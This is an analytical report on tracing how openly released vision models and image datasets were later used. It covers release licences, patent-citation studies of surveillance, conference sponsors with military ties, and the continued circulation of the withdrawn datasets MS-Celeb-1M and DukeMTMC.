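# What openly released computer vision models were later used for

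## Vision backbones, release terms and how later use is traced

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images and video, such as which objects a photograph contains, where they are and whose face it shows. Since about 2012 the field has relied mostly on neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights using example images. Training a good network from scratch takes many images and a lot of computing, so relatively few groups do it. Many of them have put the finished weights online, where a hospital, a mapping agency, an arms manufacturer or anyone else can copy them and adapt them to another task.

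Some developers attach no conditions to the use of their models, some allow only research, some list forbidden uses, and some never release the weights. It is hard to establish whether these limits affected how the models were later used, because records of downstream use (any use of a released model by someone other than its developer) are patchy.

### Backbones, pretraining and fine-tuning

Most vision systems have two parts, which *Battle of the Backbones* (Goldblum, Souri and colleagues, 2023) describes as a general feature extractor, the backbone, and a smaller component built for one task, the head. The backbone turns an image into numbers that summarise its content, and the head turns those numbers into an answer. Developers first train, or "pretrain", the backbone on a large and varied image set before anyone has a particular application in mind. For much of the 2010s that set was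 ImageNet, whose terms restrict the pictures to non-commercial research and education. Its most widely used portion holds about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories.

ResNet-50 is a fifty-layer network of a design that Microsoft researchers published in 2015. Given a photograph, it computes a list of 2,048 numbers, *h*, called the image's embedding. Its last layer then computes a score for each ImageNet category as *s* = *Wh* + *b*, where *W* is a table of 1,000 rows and 2,048 columns and *b* is a list of 1,000 offsets. The network's answer is the category with the highest score. This last layer contains 2,049,000 of the network's roughly 25.6 million weights.

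Suppose a road authority wants to sort camera images into ten types of vehicle. An engineer replaces *W* and *b* with a new last layer of ten rows, which has 10 × 2,048 + 10 = 20,490 weights, all starting from arbitrary values. The engineer then trains the model on perhaps a few thousand labelled pictures of vans, buses and lorries. The engineer can freeze the backbone and train only the new layer, which researchers call linear probing, or update all the weights, usually in small steps. Updating all the weights is full fine-tuning, but the word "fine-tuning" covers any further training of a released model on a smaller dataset for a new task.

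A few thousand pictures are enough because the pretrained layers already detect useful visual features. Early layers respond to edges and colour contrasts, middle ones to textures and simple shapes, and later ones to parts of objects such as wheels and windows, none of which has to be relearned for lorries. Training from scratch means setting some 23.5 million backbone weights from the traffic pictures alone, and with so few pictures the network will tend to fit incidental details, such as the tarmac under one camera or the light at one time of day. With a frozen backbone, the engineer only has to find the boundaries between ten types, in a feature space where similar objects are already close together. Fine-tuning the whole network changes many more weights, but starts from good values. Goldblum and colleagues add that pretraining also saves computation when task data are plentiful, and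 that varied pretraining images can make the resulting system more robust.

"Battle of the Backbones" compared publicly available backbones in more than 1,500 training runs, testing them on ordinary photographs, satellite images and chest X-rays, and on finding objects and retrieving matching pictures. Performance was strongly correlated across tasks, with the backbones that did best on one tending to do best on the others. A developer who improves a backbone for classifying holiday photographs has therefore probably improved it for aerial images too, even if nobody intended that use.

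Some uses need no new training. Images with similar content have embeddings that lie close together, so a search system can rank a collection by how close each image's embedding is to that of a query picture. Face recognition works the same way, using a network trained to give nearby embeddings to photographs of the same person. An object detector, which draws boxes around objects and names them, typically puts a different kind of head on a backbone.

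*Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes release, the decision to make a component available, from access, which also depends on whether people have the resources and skill to use it. Even when the largest language models are free to download, running them takes substantial hardware. ResNet-50's weights take up only about 100 megabytes, and the model runs on an ordinary laptop. For vision backbones this small, the release terms are almost the only barrier a developer can set up.

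### Forms of release, from least control to most

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, placed release options for generative systems on a scale from fully closed to fully open. Greater openness makes outside research easier and control harder. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) likewise treats open versus closed as a false choice. The same scale works for vision models if one also distinguishes the licences under which people download them.

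A permissive licence leaves the developer with the least control. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* that the MIT and Apache licences, the usual choices, let anyone copy, change and sell the work without restricting how they use it. Some developers publish under Apache 2.0 and add a separate policy that forbids risky applications. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that the licence gives such a policy no basis, because it grants broad rights without conditions and its list of conditions for redistribution is complete.

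A research-only licence allows study and experiment but not commercial products. It can deter a company with lawyers and customers. However, it restricts use by type of activity rather than by potential harm, so a police laboratory or a defence institute may well qualify unless the wording excludes them.

Use-based licences permit copying, often for commercial purposes, but forbid specific uses. McDuff and colleagues date the proposal to 2018. The licence for BLOOM, a multilingual language model, forbids using it to predict whether a person will commit a crime, among other things. On paper, such a licence may allow more than a research-only one. It ranks higher here because the developer chooses which uses to forbid, and because the terms commonly bind anyone who passes on a derivative (a dataset or model made from the original). These licences are hard to enforce. *Behavioral Use Licensing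 for Responsible AI* (2020), an early statement of the idea, gives the example of a large corporation that breaks the licence terms of a lone developer with little money. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) adds that software that scans code can find a licensed model but is much less able to show what its user does with it.

How common these licences are depends on the measure. In January 2024 McDuff and colleagues counted responsible AI licences, the best-known use-based family, on 24.0 per cent of 174,163 licensed models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. In 2025 they counted them on 12.1 per cent of almost 650,000. If the categories match, the number of such models nearly doubled while their share halved. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts downloads instead, and finds that licences with usage policies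 are displacing those that allow open use. Both findings can be true if a few heavily downloaded model families carry usage policies.

With a gated download, applicants give a name and a purpose, and the developer decides who receives the weights. Solaiman considers gating unreliable as a technical mechanism, because researchers share within their own circles and an approved user can send the weights to someone else, but says it still creates a barrier. Gating also gives the developer a list of recipients, which a licence does not.

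In a staged release, the developer holds back the stronger versions of a model for a time. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, and studied possible harms between releases. A developer has full control of any version it has not yet published, and can still decide not to publish it. That control ends with the last stage, or earlier if the weights leak. Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on a hosted service before releasing the weights, and by Solaiman's account the weights leaked after 12 days.

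Hosted access keeps the weights on the developer's servers, where customers send images and receive answers. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), this lets the developer enforce its policies, monitor customers and revoke their access. The developer can also limit how many requests a customer makes. Outside researchers can examine only what the interface exposes. The developer's control is also incomplete, because some attacks require only the ability to query the model.

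### Tracing later use

The most direct method would be to start from a product and work back to the model inside it. In *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, Garcia and Katirai (2026) consider this often unworkable for military and surveillance products because the data are not public unless someone leaks them. They instead examined 469 companies and research institutes that had sponsored the three main vision conferences, and found documented military or surveillance ties for 44 per cent. This helps show who funds the field, but does not identify the models that sponsors use.

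Citations are the easiest record to collect, but an author who cites the ResNet paper may have downloaded the weights, retrained the same design from scratch, or only mentioned it in a list of earlier work. In *Lens or Prism?*, Roach and Cohen (2012) matched patents to survey answers from industrial research laboratories and found that patent citations reflect published knowledge but appear to miss what firms obtain privately or by contract. They also found that firms' strategies for patenting and citing distort the count, and that references to journals and conferences measured the use of public research better than references to other patents did. The study predates the widespread use of released weights, but downloading weights doesn't require a citation either, so there is little reason to expect patent citations to record it more reliably.

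Public code gives stronger evidence, because researchers can search it for files that both import a model library and load a pretrained model. *PeaTMOSS* (2024) records 44,337 links between 281,638 pretrained models and 28,575 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined 401 of those projects. Only 21.2 per cent documented their models anywhere outside the code, so a search of manuals and descriptions would miss most of the projects. More than half used several models, many of them interchangeable, so the code alone may not be enough to tell which one ran.

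A line of code that loads a model can also overstate how much the model is used. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) followed 323 projects through 4,988 releases and found that developers tend to add models without removing old ones. Some had added a model only to test another. None of these searches covers private code, which probably contains most commercial and nearly all military systems.

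Model-sharing sites also let uploaders declare a model's parent. Someone who uploads a fine-tuned model to Hugging Face can name the model it came from, and a chain of these declarations gives the model's lineage, meaning the datasets and models it descends from. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) note in *modelDNA* that the field is optional and that nobody verifies it. They cite an earlier measurement in which more than 60 per cent of models on the site documented no parent. A declaration can also omit the true parent. In 2024 outsiders showed that Llama3-V, a model for images and text, was largely a copy of another group's work.

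Comparing the weights themselves can catch such cases, because a fine-tuned network's weights usually stay numerically close to its parent's. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool identified the right parent for all 13 derived language models in a test set, with no false alarms. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) explores the same kind of inference for vision networks. In *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) describe a complementary method in which the developer hides a watermark in the weights before release. However, comparison requires a copy of the suspect model, which the owner of a hosted service or a sealed device will not supply. It also cannot detect distillation, where someone trains a new network to imitate another's outputs and so reproduces its abilities without copying its weights.

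*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) uses thousands of requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army published in 2023 and 2024 to identify the army's priorities and ambitions. A request shows that a buyer wanted a capability. Establishing whether a supplier delivered it, and which backbone it was built on, requires other documents, such as a contract, technical annex or acceptance test.

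The remaining method is to examine captured or leaked systems. It comes closest to proof, but the findings often identify only the hardware. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reported that Ukraine's military intelligence had identified the computer inside the V2U, a strike drone that the agency says searches for and selects targets autonomously. It was a Chinese minicomputer built around an NVIDIA Jetson Orin, a compact module for running AI software. *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile* (Ukrainska Pravda, 2026) reported that a similar examination had also identified a Jetson Orin. Such a module can run almost any released vision model. To determine which one it ran, an examiner has to read the weights or identifying text from its storage, and a manufacturer can encrypt or erase both.

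### A four-step scale of evidence

These methods support claims of very different strength. Accounts of "military use" or "medical use" often mix strong and weak claims, so the scale below separates them.

| Step | What the evidence establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Citation | A paper, patent or manual refers to the model or to the work behind it | Whether the citing party ever had the weights |
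| 2. Derivative | Someone has made a dataset or model from the released one | Whether anyone uses the derivative outside an experiment |
| 3. Documented use | Records or well-supported reporting show a named organisation using the model or a derivative | Which version it uses, how widely, and whether the model is still in service |
| 4. Recovery | Examiners have found the model or a derivative in a deployed system | How much the system's behaviour depends on it |

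Several pieces of weak evidence do not count as strong evidence here. If a drone maker cites a detector in a patent and also sells drones to an army, the case is still at step 1, even though it is natural to infer that the army's drones use the detector. The hardware findings alone place the V2U at step 4 for the Jetson module, but not at any step for a particular vision model.

The scale measures how well a link is documented, not how likely or important it is. Academic medical researchers publish their derivatives, so links in their field easily reach step 2. Armies and intelligence services publish little, so their use may be extensive even when the public record stays at step 1. Comparisons between fields have to allow for this difference in publishing.

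### When a restriction counts as having changed the outcome

A restricted release limits who may have a model or what they may do with it. The effect of the restriction is the difference between what happened and what would have happened had the developer released the same model without limits. The outcome compared might be the number of police forces running the model five years later. Only the outcome under the restriction can be observed. A case of misuse under a restrictive licence therefore does not prove the licence useless, since open release might have led to ten such cases. Nor does an absence of misuse show that the licence worked if nobody wanted the model for that purpose. Three proxies give indirect evidence of this effect.

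The first proxy is the time until a substitute appeared, meaning an unrestricted model that does the same job. If an equally good one became available after eight months, the restriction denied the capability for at most eight months to anyone able to use the substitute. For general-purpose AI, Bengio and colleagues put open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, less than a year behind the leading closed ones. The proxy has two weaknesses. Whether a substitute is equally good depends on the user, since one that satisfies a hobbyist may not meet a border agency's needs. A restriction may also lead researchers who cannot get a model to rebuild it, in which case the substitute's arrival date is partly an effect of the restriction.

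The second proxy is the share of copies that kept the restriction, which shows whether the terms survived as people passed the model on. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) audited 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects and found that 35.5 per cent of the steps from a model to an application removed restrictive clauses by relicensing under permissive terms. The other 64.5 per cent did not necessarily keep a restriction, since some of the models may never have had one. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) finds the same drift between models. The licence of Google's Gemma family forbids certain uses and requires that every recipient get a copy of the terms, but derivatives most often replace it with Apache 2.0 or MIT.

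Missing licence text is a poor guide to whether a developer broke the licence. Developers may carelessly relabel a model but use it for something the original terms allowed, or copy the terms faithfully and then ignore them. This measure also misses firms that read the licence and decided not to use the model, because they leave no copy to count. Those firms are the clearest examples of a restriction working.

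The third proxy, continued use after withdrawal, applies where a developer has taken down a model or dataset. Researchers can count new papers, derivatives and downloads from unofficial mirrors that date from after the removal, and compare them with the trend before it and with similar models that stayed up. The comparison matters because interest in most models fades anyway as better ones arrive. A paper published six months after a withdrawal may report experiments finished before it, and a product may keep running an old copy for years without anyone deciding again to use it. New projects that begin well after the removal are therefore better evidence that the withdrawn files still circulate.

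## Patents and companies that build on vision research

To get a patent, a company must describe its invention publicly, and vision patents often cite research papers. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) used these citations to estimate how much computer vision research feeds into surveillance technology. *Nature* published a later version in 2025. Garcia and Katirai studied a similar question using companies' sponsorship of conferences. Both studies count papers and companies, so they can miss released models that are used in products.

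### How Kalluri and colleagues linked papers to patents

Kalluri and colleagues used an existing dataset, *Reliance on Science*, to find patents that cite papers from the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), the field's most influential meeting, between 1990 and 2020. Manual checks found that more than 99 per cent of the dataset's links are correct and that it captures 78 per cent of real citations. The resulting collection contains more than 19,000 papers and more than 23,000 patents.

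A team of six then read 100 papers and 100 patents line by line, including the figures. The sample ran from 2010 onwards and paired each paper with a patent that cites it. For each technology, the team recorded the most specific kind of human data it extracts. For example, they classified a method that tracks both bodies and faces under body parts. Half the documents had more than one reader, and the readers settled disagreements by discussion.

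| Most specific data extracted | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Human body parts, most often faces | 35% | 27% |
| Human bodies | 36% | 38% |
| Human spaces, such as homes, offices and streets | 18% | 16% |
| Other personal data, such as preferences or social status | 1% | 5% |
| Unspecified ("images", "objects") | 9% | 13% |
| Non-human data only | 1% | 1% |

The first four rows add up to 90 per cent of papers and 86 per cent of patents. The preprint's main text gives 90 per cent for papers and patents together. Nature Asia's *コンピューターサイエンス:コンピュータービジョンの研究が監視技術にどのように活用されているか* (2025), a press summary of the published article in Japanese and English, gives separate figures, which are the ones to use. Bodies and body parts alone account for 68 per cent of the 200 documents.

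Some of the "unspecified" documents may also concern people. Kalluri and colleagues found papers and patents that define "objects" to include humans and then never mention humans again. One paper on classifying objects never mentions people in its text, but its first figure includes the classes "person", "people" and "person sitting" in tiny type. The readers also looked for designs that would hinder surveillance, such as one that keeps all data under the control of the person it describes, but found none.

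The full collection of 23,000 patents was too large to read this way, so the team searched it for 57 indicator words, including "surveillance", "facial recognition", "prisoner", "pedestrian", "street" and "hand". They counted a patent as a surveillance patent if it contained at least one of these words, and a paper as used in surveillance if at least one such patent cited it.

The preprint reports that, by this measure, surveillance patents cited 50 per cent of the 664 papers from the 1990s that had any citing patent, and 79 per cent of the 2,327 from the 2010s. That is about 330 papers in the earlier decade and 1,840 in the later one, a more than fivefold rise. Most of the rise comes from growth in the number of papers cited in any patent, which increased three and a half times, while the surveillance share increased by a factor of 1.6. The number cited only in non-surveillance patents rose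 from about 330 to 490. Each "decade" covers eight years, because CVPR did not take place in 1990 or 1995 and the team left out 2018 and 2019, whose papers had had too little time to be cited in patents.

Kalluri and colleagues also argue against blaming a few laboratories. Among institutions with at least ten papers cited in patents, 74 per cent had more than half of those papers cited in surveillance patents. The same was true of 83 per cent of countries and 69 per cent of subfields. Trinity College Dublin, where co-author Abeba Birhane works, names Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University and MIT as the three institutions with the most papers cited in surveillance patents. That ranking counts papers, so it favours institutions that publish a lot.

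### What the study counts as surveillance

The preprint's most general definition of surveillance is gathering, extracting or attending to data that someone can connect to other people. That covers a car that brakes for pedestrians and software that recognises the furniture in an office. In 404 Media's *How the “Surveillance AI Pipeline” Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, Luca Soldaini, another co-author, defended including cars because they record passers-by without their consent and police have asked for the footage. This is a good reason to worry about the recordings, but it doesn't make the pedestrian detector a surveillance product. Readers who take surveillance to mean watching people in order to control them will overestimate how common it is.

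The indicator words also introduce errors. As printed, the list would flag a patent for the phrase "on the other hand", or for mentioning the Patent Office. The team tested each word by reading ten random patents that contained it, and dropped unreliable ones such as "store", which usually referred to computer memory. But with only ten patents, a word that is misleading in one patent out of five would show no misleading case about 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). A single word is enough to flag a patent, so the errors of all 57 words accumulate.

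A single flagged patent is enough to classify a paper as used in surveillance, so papers cited by more patents are more likely to be counted. More than 11,000 of the 23,000 patents, or about half, contain an indicator word. If each patent citing a paper had an independent one-in-two chance of containing one, a paper with *k* citing patents would be counted with probability 1 − 0.5^*k*, which is 50 per cent for one patent, 75 per cent for two and 88 per cent for three. The share of papers counted could therefore rise from 50 to 79 per cent with no change in what patents are for, if papers simply attracted more of them. This effect is weaker if patents citing the same paper resemble each other, as they tend to. It is also unclear whether the number of patents per paper rose, since papers from the 1990s have had longer to collect citations. In either case, the 79 per cent is a share of papers,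 not the share of vision patents that concern surveillance.

The readers found human data in 86 per cent of the patents they read, whereas the word search flagged only about half of the whole collection. The two samples cover different periods and the team drew them differently, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the search misses at least as many patents as it wrongly includes by the team's own definition. Kalluri and colleagues call their counts a lower bound, partly because they could search only the abstract of some patents. The main disagreement is therefore over the definition, which better software would not settle.

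The team responds to the charge of reading too much into the documents by saying that it relies on self-reported uses. Authors and patent applicants have to be willing to defend what they write, so nobody can put the results down to misuse that the inventors failed to foresee. This reply is strong for the 200 documents that the team read, including a patent that proposes automated patrols of the borders between the United States and its neighbours. It is much weaker for the word search, because the appearance of "street" in a patent is not a declaration of purpose. Even a declared purpose is only an intention, and applicants commonly list every use they can think of. One patent in the sample names language translation, online search and personal recommendations in a single sentence.

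### From a citation to a product

A patent may cite a paper because the inventors built on it, because the law requires disclosure, or as background. *Discoverability matters* (2026) describes these functions and a long-running dispute over the citations that patent examiners add. Some researchers consider these citations noise, since the inventor may never have seen the paper. Others find that examiners pick closely related work. Either way, an examiner's citation is evidence about how similar two technologies are, not about where the inventor got the idea.

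American law makes the problem worse. Applicants in the United States have a "duty of candor", which means they must disclose all the relevant earlier work they know of. A violation can make the patent unenforceable, so it is safer to cite too much. Rose, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Flow of Knowledge From Science to Technology Using Deep Learning*, trained a language model to measure how similar patents and papers are in content, and found that cited papers tend to be less related to the patent in jurisdictions with such a duty. They used the same citation dataset as Kalluri and colleagues, in which American patents account for about 34 million of 47 million links. A related warning sign is that only 24 per cent of the academic articles listed on a patent's front page also appear in its main text, according to *Linking Science and Industry* (2025).

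The delay between papers and patents is another source of error, but it probably makes the fivefold rise too low rather than too high. Kalluri and colleagues assumed that a patent follows the paper it uses by three to four years. Rose and colleagues found a median of eight years among European patents that cite at least five papers. Vision research may reach patents faster than science as a whole. If it doesn't, many patents citing papers from the mid-2010s had yet to appear when Kalluri and colleagues did their analysis.

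Even an invention that does draw on the paper may not lead to a product. The US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics cautions in *Intellectual Property Measures in Context* that many patented inventions never reach the market. In *Win, lose or draw?* (2016), Walsh, Lee and Jung surveyed American inventors and estimated that 55 per cent of triadic patents were commercialised. Applicants file triadic patents in the United States, Europe and Japan, which is expensive, so the share for ordinary patents is probably lower. Another 17 per cent of the triadic patents went unused and served at least partly for pre-emption, so a company may hold a face recognition patent mainly to stop a competitor from getting it. Even when a patent is commercialised, that doesn't show who bought the product or what they did with it.

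Patent citations cannot be used to trace how companies use released weights. A patent that cites a paper does not show whether the company downloaded the model, and a company that did download it may build a camera system around it without ever applying for a patent.

### A much smaller count from CSET

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, found a very different number. In *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022) examined about 260,000 English-language vision papers from 2015 to 2019. They used a language model to identify the research problem in each title and abstract, then counted papers on six problems: recognising faces, re-identifying a person across cameras, recognising actions, recognising emotions, counting crowds, and detecting attempts to fool a face recognition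 system. About 14,000 papers, or 5.5 per cent, addressed at least one of these problems.

The count excluded vehicle tracking, general terms such as "video surveillance", and techniques with many applications, such as removing noise from images. Even with the general surveillance terms included, the total would have stayed under 7 per cent. The share was fairly stable over the five years.

The two studies count different things, so their figures of 5.5 per cent and 79 per cent are compatible. Acharya and colleagues classify papers across the whole vision literature by the problem each one addresses. Kalluri and colleagues consider only CVPR papers cited by later patents, and classify them by the vocabulary of those patents. A paper on training image classifiers more efficiently would not count towards the CSET figure but could easily count towards the other. The CSET figure is the better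 guide to what vision researchers work on. The patent figure comes closer to showing how widely their methods might spread, though for the reasons above it is a loose upper estimate.

Acharya and colleagues give an example of why the smaller figure cannot settle the matter. The most-cited 2019 paper on person re-identification trained a network to follow people across six cameras in a supermarket. Its results suggested that general-purpose improvements in training had contributed more to recent progress than methods specific to re-identification. Roughly half of that year's vision papers addressed general-purpose problems. Pretrained backbones belong to that half, so a count of surveillance research will leave most of them out even if surveillance companies depend on them.

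### The companies that sponsor vision conferences

Garcia and Katirai collected the sponsors of 36 editions of the computer vision conferences CVPR, ICCV and ECCV between 2004 and 2024. They removed duplicates and bodies such as universities and publishers, and compiled the remaining 469 into a dataset called CVWeap. They checked each sponsor's website for military or surveillance products. Where they found none, they searched the web for the sponsor's name together with "military", "defence" or "surveillance". Finally, they compared the list with six public databases of arms makers, surveillance suppliers and similar companies.

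Garcia and Katirai found military ties for 136 sponsors (29 per cent) and surveillance ties for another 70 (15 per cent). Sponsors with both kinds of ties were counted only as military, so the 15 per cent leaves them out. Some sponsors are open about their business, including Lockheed Martin, Raytheon and the drone maker Anduril. For about a third of the sponsors with ties, the evidence came only from outside sources. Garcia and Katirai call these companies "opaque" and at one point write that they hide the connection, but the method shows only that the two researchers did not find it on the companies' websites.

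CVPR had few sponsors from 2009 to 2011, and more than 78 per cent of them had military ties. The number of sponsors with military ties grew afterwards, but the number of other sponsors grew faster. Almost no surveillance companies were sponsors until about 2014, when neural networks made face recognition far more accurate. In the whole dataset, 83 per cent of sponsors in the face recognition business had surveillance ties, and 79 per cent of those in data collection and labelling had military or surveillance ties, mainly through contracts with defence and law enforcement agencies. Some business categories contain only a handful of sponsors, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

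One person did most of the labelling, although the second author reviewed every surveillance label. The sources are also skewed towards English, which may help explain why only 9 per cent of Chinese sponsors have recorded military ties, against 38 per cent of American ones. Even without that skew, a list of sponsors would miss the work of Chinese military researchers on object detectors. A larger problem here is that each label applies to a whole company, so a conglomerate with one defence contract counts as military even if its vision researchers work on photo albums.

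At ECCV in 2020, a workshop on fair face recognition ran a competition to reduce errors linked to gender and skin colour. It drew 151 participants and more than 1,800 submissions. AnyVision, an Israeli face recognition company later renamed Oosto, labelled the images and paid for the prizes of €1,000, €500 and €500. Garcia and Katirai report that its systems operate across the occupied Palestinian territories. They argue that because face recognition tends to be less accurate for people who aren't white, a company that monitors Arab communities has an obvious interest in "fairness". The sponsorship and labelling are on record, and the motive is plausible. But Garcia and Katirai present no evidence that AnyVision used any of the submitted methods in its product, so the documents don't fully support their claim that the case confirms fairness research can serve as a weapon.

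The other case concerns landmines, which killed or injured 6,279 people in 2024, most of them civilians. NATO's science programme funded two projects on detecting them. One used drone video to find clusters of honeybees trained to seek out explosive residue, and the other built a set of synthetic microwave images for detecting buried mines. The documented application is humanitarian, and communities that live among mines badly need these techniques, though an army could also use them to clear its way into enemy territory. Garcia and Katirai conclude that looking only at the funder can hide a legitimate civilian purpose. In the face recognition case, by contrast, a project with a benevolent title had a surveillance company behind it. A funder's identity is a reason to investigate a project, but it is not enough to judge the project by.

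Garcia and Katirai acknowledge that their correlational data cannot establish that sponsorship caused any particular military or surveillance use. Companies sponsor conferences to recruit staff and display products as well as to influence research.

### Applying field-wide figures to a single model

The ResNet paper appeared at CVPR in 2016, within the period that Kalluri and colleagues studied. Their 79 per cent figure is an average over papers with very different numbers of citing patents, so it can't be read as the chance that ResNet was used in surveillance. If each citing patent has a one-in-two chance of involving surveillance, as assumed earlier, a paper with ten citing patents has a 99.9 per cent chance of being classed as used in surveillance. Any famous backbone is therefore almost certain to be classed that way, and the classification can't distinguish a model that police cameras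 run every day from one that patent applicants cite out of habit.

The patents themselves are more useful than the percentage. Someone investigating ResNet could list the patents that cite it, set aside those that mention it only in passing, and look for passages that describe starting from its pretrained weights. Such a passage is better evidence than a front-page citation because it concerns the released model and not just the published idea. But it only describes a way of building the invention, which the company may have abandoned, so the link would stay at the first step of the four-step evidence scale until someone found the derivative or a record of its use. The patent also names a company, whose products, contracts and public tenders the investigator can then examine. CVWeap can be used in the same way, starting from the sponsor.

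Neither dataset can show whether limits on release make a difference. The citations are to papers, which are public whatever the licence on the weights. If Microsoft had published the ResNet paper but kept the weights to itself, companies could still have cited it in the same patents, with the same indicator words, and sponsored the same conferences. Detecting any effect of withholding the weights would require data on who obtained the files and what they built with them.

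## Image datasets that were withdrawn or limited to research

Later use of a dataset is easier to document than later use of a released model. A researcher who reports training or testing a network on a set of photographs must have had the photographs, or files made from them, whereas a patent applicant can cite a paper without downloading anything. In 2019 the creators of MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, two widely used datasets of people, took them offline. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan counted how often other researchers kept using them, and looked for models trained on the pictures, in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021). Their count is a rough test of what withdrawal achieves.

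### Faces from the web and students on a campus

Microsoft researchers published MS-Celeb-1M in 2016 to help others train face recognition systems. The dataset held about 10 million photographs from the web, showing nearly 100,000 people, and its licence allowed only non-commercial research. According to Harvey's *Microsoft Celeb* (2021), Microsoft also distributed a list of a million names, 900,000 of them without pictures, so that other groups could gather the photographs themselves. Researchers from a joint laboratory of the Chinese company SenseTime and the Chinese University of Hong Kong used the list to collect about 7 million images of another 285,000 people.

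Many of the "celebrities" were just people whose work requires an online presence. Harvey searched the short biographies attached to the names and found 798 journalists, with a total of 69,219 pictures. The dataset also included 104 pictures of Laura Poitras, who makes films about surveillance.

DukeMTMC is a dataset of video from eight cameras on the campus of Duke University in North Carolina. Harvey's *Duke MTMC Dataset* (2021) describes more than 14 hours of video from 2014, showing about 2,000 people, mostly students walking between lectures. The dataset's creators published it in 2016 to test software that follows many people across several cameras, and named sports, security and surveillance as applications. The US Army Research Laboratory paid for part of the work.

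Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace investigated DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M in their MegaPixels project, later renamed Exposing.ai. They collected papers that cited each dataset, checked which ones had used it, and mapped the institutions behind them. For DukeMTMC, they found more than twice as many citations from China as from the United States. The users included the surveillance suppliers Hikvision, Megvii, SenseTime and CloudWalk. Duke's student newspaper reported in *A Duke study recorded thousands of students' faces* (2019) that two Chinese military academies had also tested software on the footage. American and European users included Microsoft and the Department of Homeland Security. Harvey lists one 2018 paper twice, under CloudWalk among the Chinese users and under IBM and IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, among the Western users. MS-Celeb-1M had a similar mix of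 users, including IBM, Hitachi, Huawei, SenseTime and China's National University of Defense Technology.

A company's paper that reports training on MS-Celeb-1M is good evidence that the company had the files and made a model from them, which is the second step of the evidence scale. It does not show whether the model, or anything learned from building it, went into a product. Harvey connects the papers to the monitoring of Uyghurs in Xinjiang because several of the companies reportedly have links to it. Gizmodo cautioned that it was unclear whether MS-Celeb-1M had played any part in the systems there.

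Both datasets disappeared from their websites in spring 2019, after Harvey and LaPlace's findings and a *Financial Times* investigation that drew on them. Peng and colleagues date the removals to April, other accounts to May or June. Microsoft told the newspaper that "the research challenge is over". According to TechSpot's *Microsoft deletes massive facial recognition data set*, the company also said that the employee who ran the site had since left. One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised in the student newspaper and said the team had broken the university ethics board's rules by filming outdoors and sharing the data without protections. Neither Microsoft nor the Duke team asked people who already had copies to stop using them.

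### Papers that used the data afterwards

Peng and colleagues chose three from 54 datasets of faces and people. MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC were the most cited datasets that their creators had withdrawn. The third, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), dates from 2007 and stayed online. The team looked for derivatives of each dataset, then gathered papers that cited the dataset or a well-known derivative. They found 1,404 papers for MS-Celeb-1M, 1,393 for DukeMTMC and 7,732 for LFW, and sampled a fifth of each group, up to 400 papers. Peng then went through the 946 sampled papers and recorded which files each had used.

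The team identified 41 derivatives: 35 datasets and six families of trained models. Of these, 21 made a new application possible. DukeMTMC-ReID, for example, consists of images of pedestrians cut out of the original video, and is used to test whether software can recognise the same person on another camera. Its makers could reuse the position of every pedestrian from the original, which is far cheaper than filming and labelling a new set. The Duke team said that it had never worked on face recognition and had not intended the data for it. But according to Harvey, the Duke images eventually ended up in QMUL-SurvFace, a dataset for low-resolution face recognition that a supplier of police software helped to fund.

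Some derived datasets had a benevolent purpose. Racial Faces in the Wild contains pictures of 12,000 people from MS-Celeb-1M, sorted into four equal groups by race, which was estimated with a commercial service from Megvii. It was designed to let researchers measure whether face recognition works worse for some groups. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of data used to study bias, lists this dataset as one reason the withdrawn pictures remained in circulation.

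In Peng's sample, papers from 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times. Since the sample covers a fifth of the papers, the full totals would be roughly 270 and 365.

| What the 2020 papers used | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| The original dataset | 11 | 1 |
| A derived dataset | 17 | 72 |
| A model trained on the data | 26 | 0 |
| Total in the sample | 54 | 73 |

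Peng and colleagues found no remaining copy of the original DukeMTMC, which the Duke team had taken down. The single use of the original is only weak evidence that the takedown reduced its use, because few people had used it even when it was available. Across all years, the sample contains 14 uses of the original and 142 of DukeMTMC-ReID, which stayed online.

MS-Celeb-1M remained available online after its withdrawal. Within two months, someone put it on Academic Torrents, a file-sharing service for research data, and by 10 June 2019 people had downloaded it 44 times. That October, the organisers of a face recognition contest with prize money from Huawei offered a 25-gigabyte download of cropped faces from it. In November, Microsoft's own researchers reported training a network on the dataset and released a smaller version of it on GitHub.

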